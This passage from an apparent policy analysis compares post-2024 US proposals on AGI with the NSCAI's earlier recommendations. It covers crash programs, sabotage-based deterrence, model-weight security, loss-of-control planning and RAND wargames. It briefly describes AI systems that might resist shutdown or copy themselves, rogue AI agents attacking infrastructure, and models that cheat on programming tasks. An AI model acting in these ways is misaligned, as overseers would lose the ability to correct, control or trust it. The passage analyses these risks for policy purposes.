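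Both of the USCC's tools were decades old, and neither depends on AGI. The commissioners also gave no investment plan for the program itself. The original Manhattan Project built secret government sites and put an army general in charge of them, whereas the USCC's tools would mostly have the government buy a lot from existing companies on good terms. The NSCAI also wanted the government to be a better customer for AI, but it never proposed a single end product for the purchases. The program is new in that respect, but its goal is not, so the change is secondary.

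The commissioners gave little evidence on the most important question, whether China was trying to build AGI. According to The Decoder, they described the two countries as neck and neck across emerging technologies, with the United States leading in AI models and China running many state-led and seemingly private efforts to catch up. They said China had published about 575,000 AI research articles against 359,000 from the United States, and had set up more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs since 2018. They also expected the Chinese military to use AI for faster decisions, autonomous weapons and propaganda. This evidence supports the claim that China wants to be good at AI, which the earlier authors also believed, but it does not show that China was trying to build AGI.

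Critics noticed on the day of publication that the nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the report contained no evidence for this. The critics read China's 2017 national AI plan, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as ordinary industrial ambition. They compared the claim about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

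Some of this criticism is weaker than it seems. A public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT. The commissioners also receive classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish. Errors such as the repeated references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" show carelessness, but the commissioners could still be right about the importance of AGI.

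The absence of any recommendation on AI safety, alignment or evaluation is harder to defend. The commissioners proposed acquiring a system better than the best human minds at every task, but did not ask how anyone would control it. The program could also create the race it was meant to win. If Beijing was not pursuing AGI in 2024, an American Manhattan Project would have given it a strong reason to start.

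The commission does not seem to have kept the idea. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) makes 28 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* puts a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top. It would combine existing offices, including those that run export controls and sanctions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. None of the USCC report's twelve chapters is about AI. The introduction mentions AI once, alongside quantum computing, as an "over-the-horizon" technology, although the commission had called for a wartime effort on it a year earlier. Helberg was no longer a commissioner by then, which may partly explain the change.

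USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) returned to AI with a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes two main proposals on AI. One would require independent security checks and time-limited permits before anyone used Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights are free to download) in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data. The other would make companies that export advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary does not mention an AGI program, but it is short and could have missed one of the 30 recommendations. The evidence therefore shows only that the crash program lost its place at the top in 2025 and was not among the AI proposals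 that drew attention in 2026.

Like the DX rating, the chip certificate would reserve scarce hardware for American users. The commission kept that aim but seems to have dropped the language of a race to AGI. Its view of China had also changed. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that China still had far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of export controls. If that is right, China was in a worse position to win a race to AGI than "neck and neck" had implied.

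### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Four months after the USCC's proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a crash program would be dangerous even if well run. Like the USCC, they expected AI to transform the balance of power, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

They argue that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer could run many copies at once, each helping to build a better successor, and years of progress might take months. A state that reached superintelligence this way might be able to dominate all others. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed.

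Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer that rivals would respond to a bid for superintelligence by spying on the project, then trying to spoil its training runs with covert cyberattacks. If that failed, they could attack the power supply or even the data centers. Large data centers are hard to hide and depend on equipment that is easy to damage. Since the United States and China could each do this to the other, neither could count on finishing its project. The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers.

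*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways to keep deterrence based on the threat of sabotage stable. Governments should make clear in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate, so that a small act of sabotage does not lead to war by accident. They should also build large data centers away from cities and be open enough about their own work that a rival does not mistake an ordinary commercial service for a bid for superintelligence.

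Hendrycks and his colleagues argue against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would probably respond by stealing the results or sabotaging the work. An enormous state-run computing site, staffed by researchers who had suddenly stopped publishing, would be about the clearest sign that a country was seeking dominance. The project's supporters had to assume that China would see this and do nothing.

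The paper's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation covers chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities, and competitiveness includes making more chips and drones in the US. Most of the competitiveness part would be familiar to readers of the NSCAI's report.

The objections focused on deterrence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction threatened retaliation to deter states from using weapons they already had, whereas MAIM would threaten an attack to stop a state from acquiring a capability. The closer comparison is with preventive strikes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which are not generally seen as stabilizing.

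Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, raised more practical doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A missile launch is easy to see, but a better training method may exist only in a few files and a few people's heads, so a government might not know that its rival was close. It also couldn't be sure that sabotage would succeed or do lasting damage, whereas nuclear deterrence worked partly because nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon would do.

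Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Broadly, they argued that deterrence does not require certainty or a perfectly drawn red line. Governments already spy on AI companies, whose security is weak, and a leader who thinks sabotage is fairly likely has reason to hold back. They also argued that the alternatives were worse.

The reply on visibility is reasonable, but it makes the strategy depend on AI companies staying easy to spy on. If the United States secured its laboratories well, China would know less about their progress and might strike earlier out of fear. The reply to the doubts about lasting damage seems weaker. A setback of a few months could be decisive between two close rivals, but a state that expected only short delays might accept them and build extra data centers, so sabotage might well slow the race without deterring anyone.

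The earlier AI reports contain no similar proposal. The method is old in nuclear policy, where governments have used bombs and computer viruses against other countries' programs. The proposal depends heavily on AGI, or on something beyond it, because no government would risk a war over another country's ordinary military software, such as truck maintenance software.

It is a candidate for third-order change because its goal differs from that of the NSCAI, which wanted the United States to stay ahead and hardly considered that being too far ahead might be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put more weight on preventing a bid for total dominance by anyone, including the United States, than on winning. The third-order classification is doubtful because the competitiveness part of their strategy keeps much of the older aim.

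Schmidt's name on the paper is striking, given his role at the NSCAI and at SCSP, which had asked for Manhattan-style programs only two months before. This does not show that Schmidt changed his mind, because Hendrycks was the lead author and SCSP's memo may not express its founder's views. Still, three groups that took AGI seriously recommended different responses between November 2024 and March 2025. One recommended a single crash program, another recommended several parallel programs, and the third recommended a standoff in which nobody could safely start one.

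RAND kept working on the instability problem. Mitre and Predd were among the series editors of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The AGI framing brought in people who study war. The contributors included Mueller; James Fearon, a political scientist known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off; and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control and nuclear proliferation.

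### Protecting model weights from foreign states

Stealing a trained model is much cheaper than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. It is also harder to secure than a blueprint, because the company has to keep copies running on thousands of chips to serve its customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the hardware. It defines five levels of security by the attacker each could stop, from amateurs at the lowest level to the most capable states' top-priority operations at the highest. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could yet meet the highest level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) concludes from RAND's work that stopping a determined state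 may be impossible without government help.

Many of the measures are much stricter versions of ordinary security. A company can keep fewer copies, let fewer people near them and watch its own staff more closely. It can also cap how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy out, which gives someone time to notice.

Defense contractors have guarded secret designs for generations, and the NSCAI had wanted similar help for research institutions, so the instrument is old, although what it protects and the scale of protection are new. As long as the government was only offering more help, this was at most a first-order change.

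The security recommendation becomes a second-order change if the government makes security compulsory. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from after the 2026 elections, Wiblin suggested that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. A legal condition on training would be a different instrument from anything in the NSCAI's chapter on protecting technology. Wiblin thought it "entirely possible" that China was already stealing weights and had better access to American models than the US government did, but he offered no evidence for this there.

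Even when a model's weights are guarded, a rival can send the model a very large number of questions and train its own system on the answers. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. Its recommendations include sharing information about threats, strengthening defenses and penalizing illicit extraction.

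The chairmen who introduced that report compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment rather than arguing from AGI. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it then cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairmen worried mainly that American businesses increasingly depend on weights that Chinese companies give away. A strategist who thought only about theft would miss this, because anyone can download these models without stealing them.

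### Planning for loss of control

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, before any of the AGI reports appeared. They require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles were written for something like a malfunctioning drone or targeting program, on the assumption that the off switch would work. They offer little help with Mitre's artificial entity, which might resist being shut down or might already have copied itself elsewhere.

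In its early 2024 action plan, Gladstone AI named loss of control as one of the two main dangers. Mitre asked for plans to be ready in advance but did not say what they should contain. The main finding of the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* was similarly that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Governments could accept either recommendation without taking any specific action.

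Hastings-Woodhouse was much more concrete than the USCC. She assumed that the US government had already taken over AGI development, without saying whether it should, and designed seven safety features for the project, a subject the USCC had left out.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design begins with reporting, because the technical staff will see trouble before anyone in charge does. They would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed one of a listed set of dangerous abilities or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods, so it tracks ability better than a count of chips. She noted that OpenAI's safety rules then called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. She wanted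 the threshold for reporting an ability set well below the threshold for stopping work.

One proposal for emergencies is based on CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president ahead of all other traffic. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from about nine and a half hours to under one hour. An AGI project would have a similar channel for warnings about a model, a formal way for staff to dissent, and legal protection for those who did.

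Both technicians and leaders of the project could also order an emergency pause, and developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before starting it. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. A separate division would prepare responses to the theft of model weights, a rival's AGI, threats of military action and attempts by insiders to seize power.

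Most of these instruments exist elsewhere in government, so applying them to AI is a second-order change. Some of them do not depend on AGI, since Egan and colleagues recommended contingency plans and whistleblower protection without using the term. The power to stop the project is a third-order change because it would put control ahead of speed. Hastings-Woodhouse considered it essential to keep autocratic states from dominating the world with AI, but she wanted the project's leaders to be willing to abandon the race and turn to diplomacy with their rivals if they could not build AGI safely. The NSCAI allowed for caution about particular weapons but never considered that the United States might have to give up the lead on purpose.

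## Which earlier proposals do the AGI reports leave out?

The AGI reports leave out some of the NSCAI's proposals. If these reports were only the older agenda relabelled, they should also include its proposals on autonomous weapons, civil liberties and visas, since AGI is at least as good a reason for those proposals as ordinary AI. Because the AGI reports are much shorter, which proposals are missing and whether they appear elsewhere is more informative than how many are missing.

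The table compares nine proposals from 2020 and 2021 with three AGI texts: SCSP's January 2025 memo, the USCC's 2024 recommendations, and RAND's work on the AGI race. None of the three texts explicitly rejects any of the nine proposals.

| Earlier proposal | Code | Closest relative in later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge that only humans authorise nuclear use, with similar pledges from Russia and China | Not repeated | None |
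| Talks with rivals on AI and crisis stability | Redirected | Proposals for keeping the AGI race from starting a war |
| International standards for autonomous weapons | Not repeated (doubtful) | An "AI cartel" that would make military AI recognisable |
| Pentagon ethics principles for military AI | Not repeated | Plans for loss of control |
| Audits, redress and a task force on civil liberties | Not repeated | Checks on the leaders of an AGI project |
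| Disinformation task force and operations center | Not repeated | Options for attacking propaganda systems |
| Protection of Americans' data | Redirected | Controls on Chinese biotechnology firms and connected devices; protection of valuable datasets |
| Research cooperation with allies | Kept | Joint research on AGI security |
| Visas and green cards for skilled workers | Not repeated | None |

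The AGI reports leave out six of the nine earlier proposals in the table. The table covers the areas where gaps seemed most likely, so this share can't be used to estimate how much of the whole agenda was dropped.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear use

In October 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, against Armenia. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited this in its draft three months later as confirmation that autonomous military capabilities were spreading. The commissioners expected AI to shrink the time for some military decisions from minutes to seconds.

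In its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the US interest at the time. It held that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. But unchecked use around the world could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. To reduce that risk, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. It also recommended setting up venues to discuss with competitors how AI affects crisis stability, meaning how well rivals can get through a crisis without either feeling pressure to strike first, and creating international standards for developing, testing and using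 autonomous weapons.

The Special Competitive Studies Project repeated none of these in its AGI memo, although it asked for options to attack other countries' AGI systems, which would carry their own risk of escalation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to the subject in item 26 of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), which asked for a classified comparison of the Chinese military's command, surveillance and electronic warfare systems with American means of countering them, plus a list of purchases to close the gaps. Blinding a nuclear-armed rival's sensors is well known to make crises worse, but the commission did not ask for any work on that danger.

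All three AGI texts also leave out the Pentagon's ethics principles, though the plans for loss of control are loosely related to the principles' requirement of an off switch.

Crisis stability did come back, but the concern was now that the race to AGI could itself start a conflict, as Mitre had warned the Senate. The RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues is largely about this problem, and its contributors disagree. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller suggests preventing attacks on AGI projects by making them harder to hit, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals something they would value more than an attack, such as shared technology.

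Talks on crisis stability are coded "redirected" because the NSCAI wanted diplomats to discuss AI in weapons and military decisions, while the newer concern is what is happening inside AI companies. Jacob Stokes's 2026 proposal for diplomatic channels with China on AGI is another example of this change.

James Fearon's chapter comes closest to the NSCAI's concern with nuclear weapons. He doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike, or defend itself perfectly against them. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon considers whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, while the NSCAI's pledge was about who gives the order to fire.

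Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control suits AI poorly because AI's military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors could verify a treaty only by looking into military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that distinguish military AI from civilian AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Like the NSCAI, they prefer standards to a ban, so a reader could defend the label "redirected" here. But the NSCAI's standards would have covered how armies test and use their weapons, whereas an army could meet the cartel's standards with a badly tested weapon if it was clearly labelled.

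### Privacy, civil liberties and oversight

The NSCAI argued that the public would trust the government's use of AI only if it respected privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The commission wanted better tools for auditing AI systems, more openness about where agencies used them, and systems designed to preserve privacy and fairness. It also wanted people affected by a government action involving AI to have due process and a way to seek redress, and a task force to assess new concerns as the technology changed.

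None of the three AGI texts contains a counterpart. SCSP said the competition would decide the destiny of "free versus authoritarian nations" and hoped that AGI would reflect American values, but it proposed no limits on how American agencies could use AGI.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance* (2025), a companion memo for the same president, was the obvious place for such limits. SCSP listed protecting the American people among its aims, but the proposals are about faster permits, expedited approval of promising technologies, children's safety online and a national chief data officer. SCSP also wanted agencies to use AI to monitor compliance with sanctions and export controls, and to search large datasets for patterns of violation. A company or person wrongly flagged by such a system would need the redress that the NSCAI had proposed, but SCSP asked only that federal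 employees learn to use the tools.

This is not a reversal. SCSP wanted lighter regulation of companies, while the NSCAI's proposals restrained the government, and someone could easily support both.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government AGI project keeps democratic oversight, with an expert board, legal protection for dissenting staff and plans against insiders who try to seize power. Her concern was the few people who would control AGI. None of her seven safety features is equivalent to the NSCAI's safeguards for ordinary people whose lives an agency's software might affect.

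### Disinformation and data harvesting

The NSCAI's commissioners saw disinformation and data harvesting as parts of one threat. They expected foreign governments to collect data on Americans, use AI to find individuals' weaknesses, and work out how to manipulate them, much as advertisers already did. Besides the disinformation task force and its operations center, they wanted the government to better secure its databases, pay more attention to data security when screening foreign investments and supply chains, and pass national data protection legislation.

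The AGI reports still describe the threat of disinformation but leave out the earlier proposal for a task force to counter it. SCSP mentioned autonomous propaganda only as a reason to prepare attack options. In the RAND volume, Fearon worries less that AGI will cause war between great powers than that it will put weapons of mass destruction within the reach of small groups and help them run campaigns of "mass subversion" that weaken social cohesion. The editors' introduction proposes no remedy for the subversion.

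SCSP's governance memo covers harmful content, but focuses on children's exposure to drug sales, sexual exploitation and cyberbullying. It suggests moving existing staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, into a unit under a new child protection officer, who would work with platforms on voluntary rules. The memo cites a State Department report on how China seeks to reshape the global information environment, but uses it to support a claim about China's data stockpiles.

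The USCC report kept more of the earlier proposals on data protection. Its second recommendation is for government approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, including those that handle genetic data or trace people's ancestry. The fourth would extend rules on connected vehicles to appliances, industrial machinery and other devices that Chinese companies can reach remotely. Both are close to the NSCAI's aims for investment and supply-chain screening, and neither mentions AGI. The crash program is the only one of the 32 recommendations that mentions AI by name.

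The NSCAI had worried about what a foreign government could learn about a particular American, but SCSP treated data mainly as a national asset. In a footnote to its AGI memo, it said China had the advantage in data because of its large population and "less stringent data management regime". In the governance memo, it asked officials to identify datasets critical to national security and protect them from foreign exploitation while encouraging American researchers to use them. It did not ask for the data protection law.

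### Allies and immigration

SCSP's AGI memo kept the substance of the NSCAI's proposals for an allied technology coalition and research institute, but narrowed their subject to AGI security and did not specify which countries would take part. In its governance memo, SCSP wanted American officials to push back against foreign AI rules that put an unequal burden on US companies, with no exception for allies.

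The USCC's AGI program has no role for allies. Several of the commission's other recommendations include them, mainly as partners in restricting China. The commission wanted more allied support for export controls, joint controls on China's military suppliers, and hearings on a coalition against subsidised Chinese exports. It suggested developing technology with allies only in the quantum field, where the United States could also choose to act alone.

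High-skilled immigration is the most surprising omission. The NSCAI asked Congress for visa and green card reforms, and for rules that let foreign workers change jobs more easily. The 2019 CNAS blueprint had also covered visas. The case for these reforms also applies to AGI, since the companies trying to build it compete for a small number of researchers, many of them born abroad. SCSP warned in a footnote to its AGI memo that China might soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United States, but it made no proposal in response.

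SCSP's separate memo on talent is about the public sector. The governance memo also suggests temporarily placing data experts from the private sector in agencies and training data scientists for government jobs. These proposals resemble the NSCAI's chapter on technical talent in government more than its chapter on the global competition for talent.

### Why were they left out?

Some of the NSCAI's proposals would have changed little. The nuclear pledge would have affirmed existing US policy, the Pentagon had adopted its ethics principles a year before the final report, and the commissioners thought the Pentagon's weapons reviews were already rigorous. An author in 2025 had little reason to propose these again. Earlier adoption doesn't explain as well why the AGI reports omit the other proposals, such as the civil liberties task force and the visa reforms, which were not in place in 2021.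 Governments may have acted on those later, but none of the three AGI texts gives that as a reason for leaving anything out.

The short length of SCSP's AGI memo explains much of what it omits. The chapter on autonomous weapons in the NSCAI's draft is nine pages, 50% longer than the whole memo. But length cannot explain why the governance memo leaves out civil liberties, since its five pages cover a child protection officer and a public data hub.

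The USCC also had plenty of room for other topics, with recommendations on ship transponders and the safety of goods sold online, but its subject was limited. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) gives its mandate as reporting on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. How American agencies treat Americans is outside that mandate, so the USCC's silence on civil liberties is very weak evidence of a change of mind. The RAND volume was also narrow by design. Its editors noted that AGI might affect the stability of economies and institutions, but the chapters mostly use "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states.

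Another possible explanation is that attention moved from battlefield systems to general models. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe policymakers who face the prospect of AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly every economically and militarily important domain. Policymakers thinking about that prospect will probably spend less time on rules for a particular kind of drone. This fits the weapons proposals, since the AGI reports return to crisis stability as a question about the race but leave out the three steps. It does not fit civil liberties, because a general model that can read millions of messages makes surveillance cheaper. It fits immigration even less. Expecting AGI soon might be a reason to drop the NSCAI's education programs, which would take a decade to show results, but a green card for an engineer who already works in California helps at once.

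Changed political conditions seem the most plausible explanation for those two omissions. SCSP was writing for an incoming president who had campaigned on restricting immigration and cutting regulation, and its governance memo recommended a "minimalist regulatory approach". Six months after SCSP's memos, the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the White House science office to ask the public which federal rules hinder AI, and opposed sending federal AI money to states with burdensome regulations. This suggests that SCSP had judged the president's priorities well.

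The political explanation is also the hardest to check, because authors rarely say what they left out to avoid annoying a reader. A good test would compare AGI memos by the same staff for two different presidents. If the explanation is right, SCSP dropped the visa proposals because of who would read the memo, and might well have presented them to a different reader as a response to AGI.

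## Is the AGI framing what made the recommendations differ?

SCSP may have dropped the NSCAI's visa proposals because it was writing for a different president, and many other differences between the two groups of reports could have similar explanations. An ideal test of the AGI framing would compare recommendations from people who received the same facts about AI with and without the word "AGI". Nobody wrote the reports that way, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from an exercise in which officials and analysts responded to an AGI crisis, disagreements among people who all wrote about AGI, and recent documents that give similar advice for other reasons.

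### Advice to a simulated president

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading US AI company wanted direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. In a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser, participants considered options from their simulated staffs and recommended a course of action to the president.

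*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format the exercises share. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge. They need no preparation. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

The summary of Two Moonshots doesn't give the number of participants, but a rough estimate for six runs is about 80. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to about 13 people in each two-hour run.

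Participants gave quite different advice. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even though it would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought the president had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A few weeks could be decisive if AGI is a threshold beyond which one country pulls away from the others, but the departments have time to argue if it is one stage in a gradual improvement.

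Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Participants agreed more on practical steps. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help AI companies, and suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted officials to be able to check technical claims quickly, since both the Chinese deadline and the American company's announcement might have been wrong. The earlier reports also commonly recommended money, data and technical expertise in government.

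### Six runs and no comparison group

The participants in Two Moonshots all responded to a crisis about AGI, but they split over whether to confront China or bargain with it. This is reasonably good evidence that the AGI framing does not determine what people recommend. It is no evidence of what the same people would have recommended without that framing, because no group discussed the same crisis without AGI.

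The link between participants' definitions of AGI and their advice is also hard to interpret. Predd and colleagues reported that participants' judgments about a first-mover advantage motivated their choices, and the participants probably experienced it that way. But someone who arrived wanting to confront China could have picked the definition that best justified doing so. To rule this out, the organisers would have had to ask participants for their views on China beforehand or assign them definitions at random.

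RAND's staff influenced the results in other ways. They wrote the scenario and the options, and in the series generally, RAND analysts watched the sessions and then decided which issues had mattered most. The published takeaways do not include the number of participants who favored each course. Donors concerned about AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, help fund the work, although RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

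The mix of participants probably matters as well. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. One of the four groups consisted entirely of officials, while another had twelve people, of whom one was an official and nine were junior analysts. An average across such groups would be weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

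A proper experiment would need more than the six groups in Two Moonshots. Participants influence one another in discussion, so the group is the unit to compare. Suppose RAND had given three groups the AGI version and the other three a version that described the same system as "advanced AI", and all three AGI groups had recommended aggressive action while none of the others had. There are 20 ways to choose which three groups get the AGI version, so chance alone would produce that split 5 percent of the time. Any weaker result would be hard to distinguish from chance.

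With enough groups, RAND could also separate the effect of the word "AGI" from the effect of the system's abilities by using four versions of the scenario. Half the groups would read about a system that does almost any office job, and half about one that only writes software. Within each half, some groups would see the system called AGI and some would not. If groups that read about the same system gave different advice depending on the label, the word would be responsible. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun scenarios with some facts changed, for example by letting participants trace a cyberattack quickly, but they do not mention changing the vocabulary.

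Within the "Day After AGI" series, the closest thing to a comparison is between Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, which use the same format but different crises. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to be ready for a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading. Participants in all four runs then said that cooperation with China would be vital.

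That shift happened within the same groups in under two hours, while the AGI label stayed the same. People's beliefs about the facts of the crisis clearly mattered a lot. The comparison between the two scenarios is weaker evidence, because different people played them and RAND did not randomly assign people to scenarios.

### AGI writers who reject a race

The AGI framing doesn't seem to have dictated the advice, because people who use it disagree on whether to race. SCSP wanted several moonshots to acquire AGI, the USCC wanted one crash program, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warned against any such program. Later work has widened the disagreement.

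The sharpest contrast is in the RAND volume on the AGI race, whose papers RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors did not impose a common definition of AGI, so contributors used their own. Sarah Kreps defined it as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many domains, and thought it was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage doubted that the term was useful, but predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

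Kreps argued for speed, even though she gave the later date. Her reasoning starts from the security dilemma, as analysed by the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, it assumes the worst and responds in kind, which alarms the rival. Kreps thought this explained the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, and she expected a long, secretive approach to AGI to have the same effect. Once AGI existed, she thought, it could help by simulating how an adversary might interpret a blockade or a sanction.

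Brundage, who thought haste was the danger, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies that used to hold back a model for months were giving outside testers days or weeks. He conceded that better procedures explained some of the speed, but argued that if they explained all of it, companies would have been catching more of the known problems before release. Instead, they were still releasing models that cheated on programming tasks.

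Kreps's argument for speed applies only to a race that others can observe. She assumed that governments would see published test results and roughly how much computing power each developer used, and acknowledged that a state could lose out if it disclosed its progress while its rival did not. Brundage wanted strict worldwide safety and security standards that outsiders could verify. They disagree about the pace of AI, but both need some way to check what developers are doing. Kreps and colleagues might therefore have found it easier to agree on inspections than on how fast AI should advance.

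Others at RAND reject the race more directly. Frelinger and Mueller blame an all-out race on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage, and they look for an alternative in what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter of RAND's AGI center, responds to the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* with a plan based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to get past the dispute by naming two conditions for any good outcome. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival states must remain stable enough for anyone to build a society where that is possible. Both sides could probably accept these conditions, though a supporter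 of racing would say that only an American lead could secure them.

These papers are not independent, because Joel Predd worked on Two Moonshots, the common-ground paper and the Perry World House volume, and Karl Mueller wrote for that volume and worked on the Rideout strategy. Much of the disagreement with racing therefore comes from one circle of colleagues, but they took AGI as seriously as SCSP and the USCC did and still disagreed with them.

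Game theory gives one explanation of how the same framing can support opposite advice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition as a series of games and eventually adds the dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states each choose to race or to hold back, and the table gives one state's payoff.

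| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared danger** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |
| **Each racer costs both states 3** | | |
| Hold back | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 2 | −5 |

With no shared danger, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does (5 against 3 if the rival holds back, 1 against 0 if it races). Now suppose each state that races adds to the risk of a disaster, with an expected loss of 3 for both states. Each then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. If the loss is instead between 1 and 2, each state does better by doing the opposite of its rival, so each has a reason to start racing first and force the other to hold back.

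The AGI framing seems to have influenced what writers argued about more than which side they took. Nearly all the AGI writers discuss how to act in a race for one technology, a problem earlier writers barely considered. But two strategists who agree on what AGI is and on the prize for winning the race can still give opposite advice because they disagree about the chance of a disaster.

### Similar advice without AGI

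Recent documents whose arguments do not depend on AGI provide a different check. If they recommend the same measure as the AGI reports, the AGI framing was not necessary for it.

The most useful report for this question is the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), produced by a commission that met from October 2025 to June 2026. The commission resembled the NSCAI in some ways. Its members came from Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic and other companies, and two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress served as honorary co-chairs. The report covers innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies.

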